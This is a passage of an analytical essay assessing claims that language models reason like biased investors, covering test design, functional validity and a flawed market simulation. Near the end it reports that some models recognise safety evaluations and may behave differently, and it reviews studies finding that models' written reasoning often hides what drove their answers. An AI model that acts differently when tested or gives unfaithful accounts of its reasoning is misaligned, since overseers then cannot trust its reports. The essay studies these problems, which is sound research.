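Yee and Koh say it could not, because pure pattern matching cannot produce parameters that stay consistent with theory across contexts. Elsewhere they make the weaker claim that their correlations are inconsistent with "undifferentiated stereotype retrieval", meaning that the system applies one picture of the biased investor everywhere. The weaker claim doesn't support the stronger one, because a system that only matches patterns could have a separate stereotype for each kind of investor.

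Yee and Koh's own results include an apparent counterexample to the stronger claim. The models passed fewer than one in five of the adversarial scenarios on anchoring, and Yee and Koh conclude that these models anchor because they match patterns. Yet anchoring still met the theoretical prediction that its correlations with other biases would be near zero, although that is an easy prediction to meet.

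### The argument from textbooks

The case against Yee and Koh's claim has four steps:

1. The predictions come from published theory. Yee and Koh took theirs from standard behavioural models, including a 1998 model of overconfident investors.
2. Language models train on that theory. According to Horton, Filippas and Manning (2026), in *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents*, the training data include most or all published social science.
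3. A profile tells the model which part of the theory applies. A description of an overconfident investor resembles textbook passages about overconfident investors, who trust their own information over the crowd's.
4. The model can then answer each question as the textbook says that type of person would. It gives narrow ranges when asked for a forecast and ignores the crowd when asked about herding, so the two traits are related as theory predicts.

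A well-read pattern matcher would therefore agree with published theory. Suppose a model that reasons would produce the predicted correlations 90% of the time, a model with one crude stereotype 5% of the time, and a well-read pattern matcher 80% of the time. Seeing the predicted correlations multiplies the odds of reasoning over the crude stereotype by 0.90 ÷ 0.05 = 18, but over the well-read pattern matcher by only 0.90 ÷ 0.80, or about 1.1. These percentages are invented, but any realistic ones would show the same contrast.

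For some of Yee and Koh's profiles, a model would not even need the textbook. The herding-prone investor treats agreement among the crowd as information, and the extrapolative investor believes that trends tend to persist. Yee and Koh say that the profiles set an orientation without dictating behaviour, but these two nearly state the behaviour that the tasks measure.

Under the rational profile, the models were less biased than people on six of the eight measures. Yee and Koh suggest that training texts explain this result too, because those texts mostly present biases as mistakes to avoid. If such texts can make a model behave like a rational investor, they can presumably also make it behave like an overconfident one.

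One objection is that models don't automatically reproduce their training data. Horton and colleagues gave four models well-known games in which one player chooses how to divide money. The original results are almost certainly in the training data, but models given no profile chose quite differently from the human participants. When the prompt told them to care only about fairness, the total payoff or their own payoff, they nearly always chose accordingly. This objection doesn't help Yee and Koh much, because their simulated investors all had profiles.

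A stereotype can also look like a robust finding. In another of Horton and colleagues' experiments, GPT-4 judged whether it was unfair for a shop to raise the price of snow shovels after a storm. It judged four price increases, answering each time as people with six political outlooks, from socialist to libertarian. It answered 100 times for each of the 24 combinations, and in about half of them all 100 answers were identical. GPT-4 then wrote ten versions of the scenario meant to change how people with each outlook would answer, but the left-leaning characters still never rated the increases as fairer than the right-leaning ones did.

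Horton and colleagues take this as a sign that the original pattern is robust. But a model that simply associated the left with disapproval of price rises would give the same result. A better test would use a price rise that many people on the left would support, such as a higher landing fee for private jets to fund free buses.

A model can know a theory and still reason with it. Horton and colleagues compare two economics students. One has memorised the solution to the prisoner's dilemma, a standard game, and gives it whenever the game comes up. The other has memorised the definition of a solution and can apply it to games with different payoffs. Tayyar Madabushi and colleagues warn that a remembered theory can be mistaken for understanding, because people often have to work out what a model can recall. To tell the two students apart, an examiner has to ask a question that the first student's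 memorised solution doesn't answer.

### Block's lookup machine

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that could hold a sensible conversation without any intelligence. He had in mind the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Programmers first record every possible hour-long conversation in which one side's replies are sensible. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the recorded conversations that start with it, picks one at random and types the next line. After each new message from the judge, it repeats the search using everything said so far. Block concludes that the machine "has the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers did all the thinking.

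Such a machine could also pass Yee and Koh's three tests if the programmers had included every gamble and every profile. So in principle, no finite set of behavioural tests can rule out a lookup table. Block's argument is about what intelligence means, so the machine only has to be logically possible.

Physical limits restrict how far a real system could rely on memorised conversations. Block considers a rough estimate of 10¹⁵ meaningful 20-word sentences, with about 100 sentences in an hour. That gives (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible conversations, far more than the number of particles in the universe. The computer scientist Stuart Shieber examined the physical limits in *There Can Be No Turing-Test-Passing Memorizing Machines* (2014). He reports in *In Support of Behavioral Tests of Intelligence* (2015) that a machine relying on memorised conversations could pass a Turing test of no more than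 a few seconds.

A short test on a narrow subject offers much less protection. A table with 80 entries would be enough for Yee and Koh's 80 adversarial scenarios. Even a table of every gamble with whole-dollar gains and losses up to $1,000, chances from 1% to 99% and six profiles would need only

1,000 × 1,000 × 99 × 6 = 594 million entries,

which would fit on a laptop. Adding ten more facts with ten possible values each would multiply that number by ten billion. The size argument therefore works only against tests that combine many facts in new ways.

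A pattern matcher can also save space by treating similar cases alike. Block suggests that a machine might do as well as most people with a fairly small store of conversations and a "bag of tricks". He takes the tricks from Joseph Weizenbaum's program, which imitated a psychiatrist by spotting words such as "father" and giving a stock reply. Shieber's limit applies to pure memorisation, not to this mix of memorisation and tricks. The mix is a more realistic model of a language model that matches patterns, but it will treat two similar cases alike even when a small difference between them should change the answer.

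### A relation that the researchers could not find in print

One way to get past textbook knowledge is to test a relation that no textbook describes. Horton and colleagues believed they had found one, involving the fourfold pattern of risk attitudes. *Why Can't We Accurately Predict Others' Decisions?* illustrates the pattern with choices like these:

| Choice | What people tend to prefer |
|---|---|
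| A 1% chance of winning $200, or $2 for certain | The gamble |
| A 99% chance of winning $200, or $198 for certain | The certain gain |
| A 1% chance of losing $200, or a certain loss of $2 | The certain loss |
| A 99% chance of losing $200, or a certain loss of $198 | The gamble |

The two options in each row are worth the same on average. Prospect theory explains the pattern partly by assuming that people give too much weight to small probabilities and too little to large ones.

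The economist Ryan Oprea questioned whether the pattern has much to do with risk. In an experiment published in 2024, people valued sets of 100 boxes, some containing $25 and the rest nothing. In one version, they would receive the contents of one box chosen at random. In the other, they would receive the average of all 100 boxes, so there was no risk and they could calculate the right value. The pattern appeared in both versions, and Oprea concluded that it comes from the difficulty of the problem. Critics replied that participants had mistaken the riskless version for a lottery.

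Horton and colleagues repeated the experiment with five models, using $50 instead of $25 and 19 probabilities from 5% to 95%. Each model gave the guaranteed amount it considered equal in value to the boxes. The prompt either described the model as very bad at maths, average at maths or a mathematical genius, or didn't mention its ability. They ran every combination ten times for both gains and losses under both payment rules, which produced 15,200 answers.

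The two weaker models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku, gave answers far from the correct averages. The three stronger ones, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek, mostly gave the correct average, but they showed the fourfold pattern most clearly when told that they were very bad at maths. Whenever the pattern appeared in the risky version, it also appeared in the riskless one.

Horton and colleagues say they searched extensively and found no robust published link between mathematical ability and the fourfold pattern for the models to learn and apply. They found only a weak link between cognitive ability and caution about gains, and no general link for losses. They think the models most likely learned the relation indirectly, from many examples of people making decisions.

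The search seems to have missed some close matches. In *Cognitive Reflection and Decision Making*, Frederick (2005) introduced a test of three short number puzzles that tempt people into a wrong first answer, and gave it to 3,428 people. A summary of the research, *Cognitive Reflection Test (CRT)*, reports that high scorers were less cautious about gains and less willing to gamble over losses. This resembles the large-probability half of the fourfold pattern.

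*The decision paradoxes motivating Prospect Theory* (Millroth, Nilsson and Juslin, 2019) contains an even closer match. It cites four studies from 2014 to 2016 which found that people who are worse with numbers weight probabilities less evenly when they put a value on gambles. Uneven weighting strengthens the fourfold pattern, and the models likewise had to put a value on boxes. So a model could have picked up most of the relation from published research.

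The published findings are mixed, though. When Millroth and colleagues had about 1,800 people choose between gambles instead of valuing them, several effects usually attributed to uneven weighting appeared only among those who were good with numbers. In *Objective numeracy exacerbates framing effects from decision-making under political risk*, people who were better with numbers were more likely to choose the safe option when a deal was about jobs gained and the risky one when it was about jobs lost. Horton and colleagues may therefore be right that no single relation holds across tasks. But a model that matched the published findings on valuations would still have behaved as their model did.

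A model could also produce the pattern without knowing about any such relation. Suppose someone who can't work out 5% of $50 gives an answer halfway between the correct $2.50 and the middle of the range, $25. The person would value the boxes at $13.75, which is too high. At 95%, the correct value is $47.50 and the same habit gives $36.25, which is too low. For losses, the same errors mean the person would pay too much to avoid a small chance of losing and too little to avoid a large one. Guessing towards the middle therefore produces the whole fourfold pattern, and a model might guess this way when imitating someone who is bad at maths.

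Failing to find a source is therefore weak evidence that a model didn't match a pattern. Researchers can search for a published claim, but not for every pattern in the everyday text that models learn from. The result does make it unlikely that the models were reciting Oprea's paper, which was recent and used fewer probabilities.

A stronger test would use a relation that researchers discover in a new experiment with people after the model's training has ended. They would keep the result private and record in advance what a stereotype would predict. Relations that contradict the stereotype would work best. Even then, a match would show only that the model can predict people, which it might do from patterns in everyday text.

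### Quantities, invented rules and new combinations

It is harder to fake an exact quantity than the direction of an effect. A textbook may state that overconfident investors ignore the crowd, but not when a particular investor should give in. Suppose the crowd's signals are independent and right 60% of the time, so each signal that opposes the investor's own multiplies the odds against it by 1.5. An overconfident investor who believes their own signal is right 80% of the time starts with odds of 4 to 1 in its favour. Three opposing signals multiply the odds against it by about 3.4, which is too little to outweigh 4 to 1, and four multiply them by about 5.1, so the investor should change their mind at the fourth. An investor who believes their signal is right 90% of the time starts at 9 to 1 and should change their mind at the sixth. At 99%, it takes twelve. A model that had learned only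 the stereotype would ignore the crowd however many signals opposed the investor.

When a question uses an invented rule, the model has no familiar answer to repeat. The investor with a λ of 2.25 accepts an even chance of winning X or losing $100 only if X is above $225. If the exchange refunds 40% of any loss on assets whose code ends in an odd number, the loss on those assets is $60 and the threshold falls to 2.25 × 60 = $135. The investor should then accept the bet with a possible win of $150 on asset X427 but refuse it on asset X428. No textbook connects loss aversion with odd numbers, so the model has to apply the rule.

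Older models did badly when researchers took away the familiar wording. Tayyar Madabushi and colleagues describe a study in which GPT-4 solved 35.6% of planning problems about rearranging coloured blocks, compared with 78% for people. When the researchers replaced terms such as "blue block" with unrelated words or codes but kept the logic the same, GPT-4's success rate fell to 0%, or 2% when the prompt included a worked example. GPT-4 is now several generations old, so this result shows how useful the method is, not what current models can do.

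Familiar traits can also combine in ways that neither stereotype covers. Suppose the investor with a λ of 2.25 is overconfident too, and believes that the chance of winning is higher than the actual 50%. If p is the chance the investor believes in, the gamble is worth taking when

p × X > (1 − p) × 2.25 × 100.

| Chance of winning the investor believes in | Smallest acceptable win |
|---|---|
| 50% | $225 |
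| 60% | $150 |
| 70% | About $96 |

At 70%, the investor would accept a bet of $100 against $100, despite hating losses. A model that followed the loss-averse stereotype would refuse it, and one that followed the overconfident stereotype might accept any bet. Twenty such facts, each either present or absent, give more than a million combinations, so a tester can draw new ones for every trial.

A model that got nearly all of these right would be reasoning about the case even if it began by recognising an expected-value problem, just as the accountant who recognises depreciation is. Block's machine would also be reasoning about the case, because case-specific reasoning is defined in terms of decisions, not intelligence.

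### When the model recognises a test

A model may also respond to signs that it is being tested. AI companies have reported that some of their models write during safety tests that they are probably being evaluated. Counting these remarks gives only a minimum for how often models detect a test, because a model can detect one without mentioning it.

Yee and Koh's scenarios are easy to recognise as experiments. One herding scenario includes a signal that is always accurate, which real investors don't have. It also calls the crowd "previous participants", and the word "participants" shows that it is an experiment. Codes such as X427 make the question look like an exercise too. Yee and Koh's check for realism covered their invented prices but not the wording. A program trained to tell those prices from genuine market data was right only 52.3% of the time, barely better than guessing.

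Familiarity with a test could raise or lower a model's score. A model trained on accounts of the classic herding experiments may pass by treating the perfect signal as one it is meant to trust, without weighing it against the crowd. But if Oprea's critics are right, people misread a riskless task because they were familiar with lottery experiments. A model could make the same kind of mistake when a tester changes a well-known experiment.

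Testers could measure this effect by presenting the same facts both as a bare exercise and as an ordinary message from a client, with plausible invented company names and the tax rule in an attached note. If a model passes the exercise much more often than the client version, its score on the exercise overstates how well it would use the facts in practice. The client's message would be longer and less tidy, which could also lower the pass rate, so the tester should add a third version that is equally long and untidy but openly labelled as a test.

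### What a pass would rule out

Suppose a model passed sound versions of all three tests, free of the flaws in some of the printed scenarios and of the correlations that come from pooling different profiles. The table shows which simpler explanations would remain.

| How the system decides | Where it would fail |
|---|---|
| Recalls stored questions and their answers | New adversarial scenarios |
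| Gives the usual answer to each kind of question | Adversarial scenarios |
| Applies one picture of the irrational investor | Cross-parameter structure |
| Applies a separate picture of each type of investor, with the exceptions found in textbooks | Possibly nowhere |
| Works from the facts of each case | Nowhere, apart from mistakes |

Yee and Koh's tests can't reliably tell the last two rows apart, because the expected answers come from published theory, which also gives a model the material to imitate them. A tester could distinguish the two by checking whether the model's threshold moves from $225 to $150 to $96 as the investor's confidence rises, and whether it still does when the question is written as an ordinary message from a client.

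## Can behaviour be valid for a purpose when its mechanism is unknown?

Yee and Koh don't strictly need to separate a well-read pattern matcher from a model that works from the facts, because their standard, functional validity, depends only on whether behaviour is fit for a stated use. The argument for it has three premises and a conclusion:

1. What a use requires of a model is behaviour. A simulated market, for example, needs investors who respond to losses by about the right amount.
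2. Tests can show whether the model behaves as required in the cases where people will use it.
3. The model passes those tests.
4. So the model is fit for that use, even if nobody knows how it arrives at its answers.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so a critic has to reject one of them, and the first is false when the purpose is to explain how people think. Centaur, a language model trained further on more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 people in 160 psychological tasks, predicted choices better than the best models built for single tasks. Pirolli (2025) objects in *Not Even Wrong* that this line of work leads to a model of behaviour without cognition. *Zenons Demon and the Denial of Domain-Generality* (2026) adds that Centaur performs the same task in every experiment examined, reading a story about someone in an experiment and predicting how it continues. Both objections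 are compatible with good predictions, so Centaur can be valid for forecasting choices without explaining them.

For most practical uses the first premise is harmless, and the dispute is about the second.

### Thermometers, billiards and people

Yee and Koh compare their models to a thermometer, which measures temperature through calibrated responses without replicating heat. People used thermometers long before they had a good theory of heat.

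In economics, Milton Friedman (1953) argued in *The Methodology of Positive Economics* that a theory should be judged by how well it predicts the phenomena it is meant to explain, however unrealistic its assumptions. His example, which Evonomics reprints, is an expert billiard player. An observer can predict the player's shots by treating him as if he knew the formulas and made "lightning calculations" from them, although no player does. Friedman was confident in this because he believed that someone who couldn't reach essentially the same result as the calculations wouldn't be an expert.

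That belief is reasonable for billiards, because an expert has won many games on similar tables. A language model has no such record as an investor. Its training rewards it for predicting text and for giving answers that people rate highly, so only separate tests can provide evidence that it invests as a loss-averse person would. Citing Friedman does little to settle the question, because his essay can support several positions. Mäki, in *Unrealistic assumptions and unnecessary confusions*, describes it as a pool of ambiguous and inconsistent ingredients.

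A better case for functional validity comes from how researchers study people. Economists have used λ, the measure of loss aversion, for decades without agreeing on why losses weigh more than gains. Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026), in *This human study did not involve human subjects*, point out that researchers cannot directly check whether a participant's reported strategy affected what they did, and that people's accounts of their own reasons are often wrong. If behaviour alone justifies using λ for people, it seems unfair to require a known mechanism before using it for models.

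But people are alike in ways that models may not share. Someone who can define a metaphor can nearly always recognise one. Hullman and colleagues cite models that do well on one test of a concept and then fail another that anyone who understood the concept would find easy. Researchers may not know the mechanism behind a person's choices, but they know that the next person has much the same one, which they don't know about a new model.

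*From Prompts to Constructs* warns that evidence of reliability expires with each new version of a model, even an update to an old one. Yee and Koh checked this and found a correlation of 0.94 between the parameters of the June and August 2024 versions of GPT-4o. They expect larger changes to a model to matter more.

### How well did the calibration work?

The evidence for the third premise is that profiles moved the models' behaviour towards human levels, or past them. The table gives Yee and Koh's main results. Extrapolation (θ) is the share of a recent departure from the average return that an investor expects to continue. The last two columns give the biased profile's distance from the human benchmark and Yee and Koh's rating.

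| Measure | Rational profile | Biased profile | Human benchmark | Distance | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss aversion (λ) | 1.12 | 3.00 | 2.25 | +33% | Strong |
| Herding (rate of following the crowd) | 0.61 | 0.90 | 0.70 | +29% | Strong |
| Extrapolation (θ) | 0.44 | 0.88 | 0.60 | +47% | Strong |
| Anchoring (correlation with the anchor) | 0.61 | 0.67 | 0.43 | +56% | Strong |
| Probability weighting (rate of choosing long shots) | 0.12 | 0.30 | 0.35 | −14% | Moderate |
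| Overconfidence (coverage of forecast ranges) | 0.47 | 0.30 | 0.65 | −54% | Directional |
| Representativeness (weight on story ÷ weight on accounts) | 0.15 | 1.08 | 1.65 | −35% | Weak |
| Disposition effect (gains sold ÷ losses sold) | 0.06 | 0.21 | 1.60 | −87% | Weak |

Yee and Koh define a strong result as one within 20% of the human benchmark, and a moderate result as one within 50%. None of the four measures they call strong is within 20%. Anchoring is not even within 50%, and the models also failed most of its adversarial scenarios.

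The headline figures are part of the problem, because the λ values of 1.12 and 3.00 come from GPT-4o-mini alone. Averaged over the four models, λ rises from 1.42 to 2.64, which is 17% above its benchmark, and the herding rate reaches 0.83, which is 18% above its own. With these averages, both would match their ratings. Extrapolation would be moderate at 29% above its benchmark, and anchoring would still meet neither limit.

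Yee and Koh could also defend the ratings by arguing that, since λ was 1.12 under one profile and 3.00 under another, a profile in between would give 2.25. This is plausible, but they report no results for milder and stronger versions of the loss-averse profile, which would be needed to calibrate the instrument. The defence doesn't work for anchoring, because none of the four models scored below 0.51 under either kind of profile, and the whole range is above the human figure.

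The comparison with a thermometer has a deeper problem. A thermometer responds to something outside itself, such as a patient's fever. *From Prompts to Constructs* cites a causal view of validity, on which a measure is valid only if the attribute exists and changes in it cause changes in the score. In Yee and Koh's study, the researcher writes a profile, the profile changes the model's choices, and the researcher then reads λ from those choices. That λ doesn't belong to any actual investor. This is more like turning a heater's dial and checking that the room gets warmer. An accurate dial is useful, and Yee and Koh do describe their profiles as treatments that induce a parameter, but the procedure doesn't measure an attribute that exists independently of the profile.

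### Does the simulated market produce momentum?

Yee and Koh also tested whether their parameters have economic meaning outside the experiments. They put GPT-4o-mini's θ of 0.88 into a simulated market and looked for momentum, the tendency of recent returns to continue for a while.

The market has one asset, whose true value v_t takes a random step each month. Half of the traders are rational and expect next month's value to equal this month's. The other half extrapolate, and expect

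v_t + θ × (v_t − v_{t−1}).

Yee and Koh report an average correlation of +0.18 between returns one to six months apart and −0.12 between returns one to two years apart. The corresponding correlations they give for real American shares from 1965 to 1989 are +0.14 and −0.10. They conclude that θ predicts real market phenomena.

The equations printed in the paper imply a different result. Each group's demand is the gap between the value it expects and the price, divided by γσ², where γ is the traders' aversion to risk and σ is the typical size of a monthly step. The price is the average of the two demands. Solving for the price gives

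p_t = [v_t + (θ/2)(v_t − v_{t−1})] ÷ (1 + γσ²).

The divisor is a constant, 1.045 with the paper's settings, so it doesn't affect any correlation and we can leave it out. Suppose the value rises from 100 to 101 and stays there. With θ = 0.88, the price jumps to 101.44 at once and drops back to 101 a month later, so the rise partly reverses instead of continuing.

The same thing happens after every step. If ε_t is this month's step in value, the price change is proportional to

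(1 + θ/2) ε_t − (θ/2) ε_{t−1}.

Each step therefore enters two successive price changes with opposite signs, and the correlation between those changes is

−(θ/2)(1 + θ/2) ÷ [(1 + θ/2)² + (θ/2)²].

At θ = 0.88, this is −(0.44 × 1.44) ÷ (1.44² + 0.44²), or about −0.28. Price changes more than a month apart share no steps, so their correlation is zero. The average over the first six months is then about −0.05 instead of +0.18, and there is no reversal after a year. Yee and Koh use percentage returns instead of price changes, but this makes little difference unless the price comes close to zero.

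The code behind the reported figures may differ from the printed equations. Yee and Koh list the simulation code among their public materials, so a reader can settle the question by comparing the two and running both.

A small difference in timing would change the sign of the correlation. If the extrapolating traders reacted a month late, the price in the example would go from 100 to 101, then 101.44, then 101. The correlation between successive price changes would be +0.18, the same as the reported figure. The match may be a coincidence, because the late version also gives +0.18 at θ = 0.60, where Yee and Koh report +0.12, and it gives −0.32 for changes two months apart. But the example shows that whether momentum appears depends on when traders react, which the language model does not determine.

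One of the robustness checks has a similar weakness. Yee and Koh replaced the two groups with traders whose θ ranged evenly from 0 to 0.88, and found a correlation of +0.15. The average θ is 0.44 in both versions, and only the average affects the price. The two markets should therefore have identical prices every month under the printed equations, so the check can't show that the result holds when the traders change.

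Even a market that produced momentum would mainly test the theory of extrapolation, because the language model supplies one number and the market would behave the same way if that number came from a survey or a roll of dice. In Yee and Koh's results, the human benchmark of 0.60 came slightly closer to real short-term momentum than the model's 0.88. A better test of the model would be to use its answers to predict forecasts that real investors had not yet made.

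### Outside the tested range

The main objection to functional validity is that tests cover only some cases, and without a known mechanism nothing justifies trusting the model in the others. In Yee and Koh's gambles, for example, the possible loss is always $100. One simulated investor might multiply the possible loss by 2.25 and refuse any win below the result, while another might refuse any win below $225. Both would make the same choices in every gamble and get a λ of 2.25. But if the possible loss doubled to $200, the first would refuse any win below $450, while the second would still accept $225.

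An instrument can also be reliable in one range and useless in another. *From Prompts to Constructs* gives the example of a clinical thermometer in boiling water. It shows the same maximum reading every time, which reveals little about the water.

Yee and Koh say their method works for the cognitive side of a bias, such as forming beliefs or handling numbers, but fails where human behaviour depends on fear, regret or social pressure, because models don't experience these. Functional validity was supposed to make such claims about mechanism unnecessary, but Yee and Koh need one to say where their results stop holding. The claim also fits their results only loosely. They rate loss aversion as strong and representativeness, or judging a company by its story, as weak. Yet their loss-averse profile describes an investor who finds losses painful, which sounds at least as emotional.

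Random sampling can also justify trust in an untested case, so the objection goes too far if it means that only a mechanism can. Hullman and colleagues describe work by Manning and Horton (2025), who defined a fixed population of economic games by varying the rules, and tested a model on a random sample of them. The model's accuracy on the sample gives an estimate, with a margin of error, of its accuracy on all the games in the population, even if it had memorised some of them. If a model makes no mistakes in 300 cases drawn at random, for instance, a tester can be 95% confident that it fails in no more than about 1% of the population.

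This guarantee applies only within the population, so it doesn't cover a new kind of client or a change in tax law. It also doesn't cover cases picked on purpose, since a person who wants the model to fail will look for the 1% of cases where it does.

### Checking a simulation against people

Hullman and colleagues distinguish two ways of using simulated people in research. In the heuristic approach, researchers show that a model resembles people in one setting and then treat the model and people as interchangeable in a related setting. Yee and Koh's comparison with published benchmarks takes this approach, because they collected no human answers to their own scenarios.

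A match between model and human results can be less informative than it looks. Hullman and colleagues cite a study of 156 experiments in which language models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects found in people, but also produced statistically significant results for up to 83% of the effects that had not been significant in people. These two maximums may come from different models. But a model with both rates would produce an effect about equally often whether or not the human study had found one, so its results would carry no information about which effects occur in the human studies.

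A model that predicts individual answers well can still give the wrong result for a whole study. Suppose it overestimates the donations of one political group by $2 and underestimates those of the other by $2. Its average error is zero, but its estimate of the difference between the groups is off by $4. In one demonstration, predictions that were 90% accurate produced an estimate with a bias of roughly 30%, and the 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40% of the time. To safely replace human participants with a model, researchers would need to show that it hadn't trained on the relevant scenarios and that its errors wouldn't distort the quantity they wanted to estimate. Hullman and colleagues note that researchers who already knew the errors wouldn't distort that quantity would have little need for the simulation.

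The alternative is statistical calibration, which combines many simulated answers with a smaller number of human ones. In its simplest form,

corrected average = average of all simulated answers + (human average − simulated average, for people who have both).

Suppose 10,000 simulated investors need a possible win of $180, on average, to accept a gamble. A random 200 of them correspond to real people, who needed $225 on average, while their simulated versions needed $190. The corrected figure is 180 + (225 − 190) = $215. A poor model makes the correction noisier but doesn't bias the result.

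This is the best-supported form of functional validity. Hullman and colleagues argue that researchers can learn from a model regardless of what goes on inside it, as long as they account rigorously for how its answers differ from people's. But they still need answers from people, and so far the simulated answers have added little. In a study of moral dilemmas, adding 100,000 simulated decisions to 10,000 human ones improved precision as much as adding 1,275 human decisions would have, or about one human decision for every 78 simulated ones.

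### Competence and consciousness

Moral judgement has no benchmark like λ = 2.25, which makes this kind of correction harder. Haas and colleagues, who warned that a model can imitate moral reasoning, propose moral competence as another basis for trust. They write that it "is likely to be the best evidence for reliable moral performance at scale", as quoted in UAB Reporter. A model whose answers depend on the relevant considerations should also do well in new cases where those considerations recur, while one that imitates familiar discussions may fail when a case has no close precedent.

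Haas and colleagues propose behavioural tests that swap relevant and irrelevant details, so their position is compatible with functional validity even though it sounds like a rejection of it. Competence in this sense is a claim about how a model's answers vary when these details change. The claim gives grounds for trusting the model in new cases because it has survived attempts to refute it.

In *Black Box Deployed*, Brophy (2025) argues that a model used for morally significant decisions needs to reliably approximate what a human moral agent would do, accept correction and earn public trust, but doesn't need moral understanding. This standard includes responding to morally relevant factors, so a model that merely produced approved phrases would fail it.

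Brophy would also accept reasons that a model composes after its decision, if people find them intelligible and morally well grounded. Such reasons might satisfy a passenger on the self-driving bus in Brophy's examples, but if they played no part in the decision, they don't help anyone predict the model's next decision.

None of this requires a view on whether a model is conscious. *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (Ward, Yang and colleagues, 2024) defines even intention by behaviour. Suppose a model is given a matched pair of messages from someone having a heart attack, and only the second mentions that an ambulance is already on its way. The model responds to the first by telling the person to call an ambulance, and to the second by suggesting aspirin instead. Under this definition, the model intended the person to call an ambulance, because it changed its advice when that outcome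 was already certain.

Ward and colleagues always measure a trait over a stated set of inputs and warn that the consistency they found may not carry over to other contexts. Claims of functional validity need the same qualification. A claim that behaviour is "valid for economic research" is incomplete unless it specifies which models, profiles and decisions it covers.

In *Functional Emotion Without Character*, Zare (2026) separates three questions about emotion in machines: what a state feels like, what it causes, and how it relates to other states. Evidence on one doesn't settle the others, so researchers can study what a state causes without deciding whether the model feels anything. This doesn't lower the standard for behaviour. Zare argues that evaluators' approval of a model's answers isn't enough to show that the model is aligned with human values. Its dispositions must also hold up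 under disturbance, unfamiliar inputs and changed incentives.

### How much evidence does each use need?

*From Prompts to Constructs* proposes that stronger claims should require more evidence. Using a model to sort text may require only evidence that it is accurate and reliable, while claiming that it explains human thought also requires evidence about how it produces its output. For practical uses, the evidence needed also depends on how serious a mistake would be and how likely someone is to catch it.

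| Use | Who can catch a mistake | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Exploration, such as choosing which experiment to run | The researcher, when people take part | A record of picking promising designs more often than chance |
| Estimation, such as measuring investors' λ | Few readers, once the figure is in print | Human answers from the same population, with a statistical correction |
| Advice to a client or patient | The person advised, sometimes | Matched pairs in realistic messages, on the version in use |
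| Unsupervised action | Perhaps nobody, until the harm occurs | All the evidence needed for advice, plus large random samples, deliberate attempts to cause failures, and monitoring in use |

Exploration needs the least evidence of validity, because a bad suggestion only wastes a study. Hullman and colleagues describe simulations of four social situations, such as bargaining over a mug, in which a model predicted the direction of 10 out of 12 effects. That is good enough for deciding what to try first, though the two it got wrong were among the smaller effects, and many effects in social science are small. Yee and Koh's profiles may already be suitable for exploration, such as checking whether an experiment's instructions confuse a loss-averse investor.

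Their results don't yet support estimation. An economist who wants to know how loss-averse investors are would do better to use the human figure of 2.25, since the models' figure depends on how the researcher wrote the profile.

Tests of a model's advice should vary the facts that clients mention. Matching the average recommendation of human advisers isn't enough, because a model could do that by giving everyone the same moderate recommendation. Clients can ask questions or get a second opinion, but they will do so only if something about the advice seems wrong. A retired client who hears that 4% is a safe amount to withdraw has little reason to doubt it.

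When a model acts without supervision, even rare failures matter. To be 95% confident that it fails in fewer than 1 in 10,000 cases, a tester would need about 30,000 random cases with no failures. At that rate, a system that made a million decisions a year could still fail 100 times. The sample would also have to resemble future cases, which nobody can guarantee when the system's own actions change what happens next. Limits on what the system may do, and a person who can stop it, reduce the harm from failures that the tests missed. Hardly any test of behaviour is large enough to find the rarest failures, which is the best practical reason to look inside the model as well.

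## What does evidence from inside the model add?

Functional validity may not require knowing the mechanism, but many tests already rely on evidence about it because they ask a model to explain its answer. To pass Yee and Sharma's tax scenario, for example, a model has to sell the losing asset and mention the tax. This requirement is useful only if the reasons a model writes down are the ones that produced its answer.

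### Do stated reasons drive the answer?

One way to check is to plant a hint. In the version used by *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025), a researcher records a model's answer to a multiple-choice question. The researcher then asks the question again, but starts with a sentence such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is C", where C is an option the model didn't choose. If the model switches to C, the hint probably caused the switch, and the researcher checks whether the written reasoning acknowledges it. The score is

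switches in which the reasoning acknowledges the hint ÷ all switches to the hinted answer.

If a hint changes 50 of a model's answers and the model acknowledges the hint in 10 of them, its acknowledgment rate is 20%. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites a 2025 finding that models trained to reason before answering acknowledge hints less than 20% of the time.

The details of the test affect what the score means. *CRoS* (2026) uses open-ended questions because a model that guesses among four options will sometimes pick the hinted one by chance. The grading instructions in *Lie to Me* (2026) give credit only when the model treats the hint as a reason for its answer, so mentioning the hint only to dismiss it doesn't count.

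A low score doesn't prove that the rest of the reasoning is false. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. For instance, the professor's opinion might lead a model to look for arguments for C, and those arguments might then produce the answer. The explanation would be accurate, but a reader still wouldn't learn that the model would have answered differently without the professor's opinion.

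Another way to check is to edit the written steps. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026), in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, gave a small model, Qwen3-4B, lists of invented facts. A list might state that Mipo's teacher is Talvi and Talvi's neighbour is Orlu, and the question would be who the neighbour of Mipo's teacher is. The model wrote down each step. The researchers then changed one, for example from Talvi to Fesk, and let the model continue. The list also named Fesk's neighbour, who would be the answer if the model relied on the edited step. The model gave that answer in 88.2% of 873 cases.

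They then repeated the test, this time changing the model's activations instead of the text. Activations are the numbers that each layer computes as it processes text. At the point where the model had written Talvi, they copied in the activations from a run in which it had written Fesk. This produced the predicted answer in 76.9% of cases. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane conclude that text editing overstates how much models rely on their written steps, by up to 20 percentage points on the easiest questions.

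Part of that gap probably comes from the second method. When the researchers changed the activations for the original fact in the prompt, which the model has to use, the answer changed in only 83% of cases. They also made the swap at layer 8 of 36, so the earlier layers still processed the original word, whereas an edit to the text affects every layer. It is harder to explain this way why the rate for a smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B, fell from 68.4% on two-step questions to 29.7% on six-step ones, while Qwen3-4B's hardly changed.

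A step can matter even if editing it leaves the answer unchanged. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) found that changing a single step in a longer chain usually had no meaningful effect, because the model could recover the right answer from the other steps. That wasn't possible with the invented facts.

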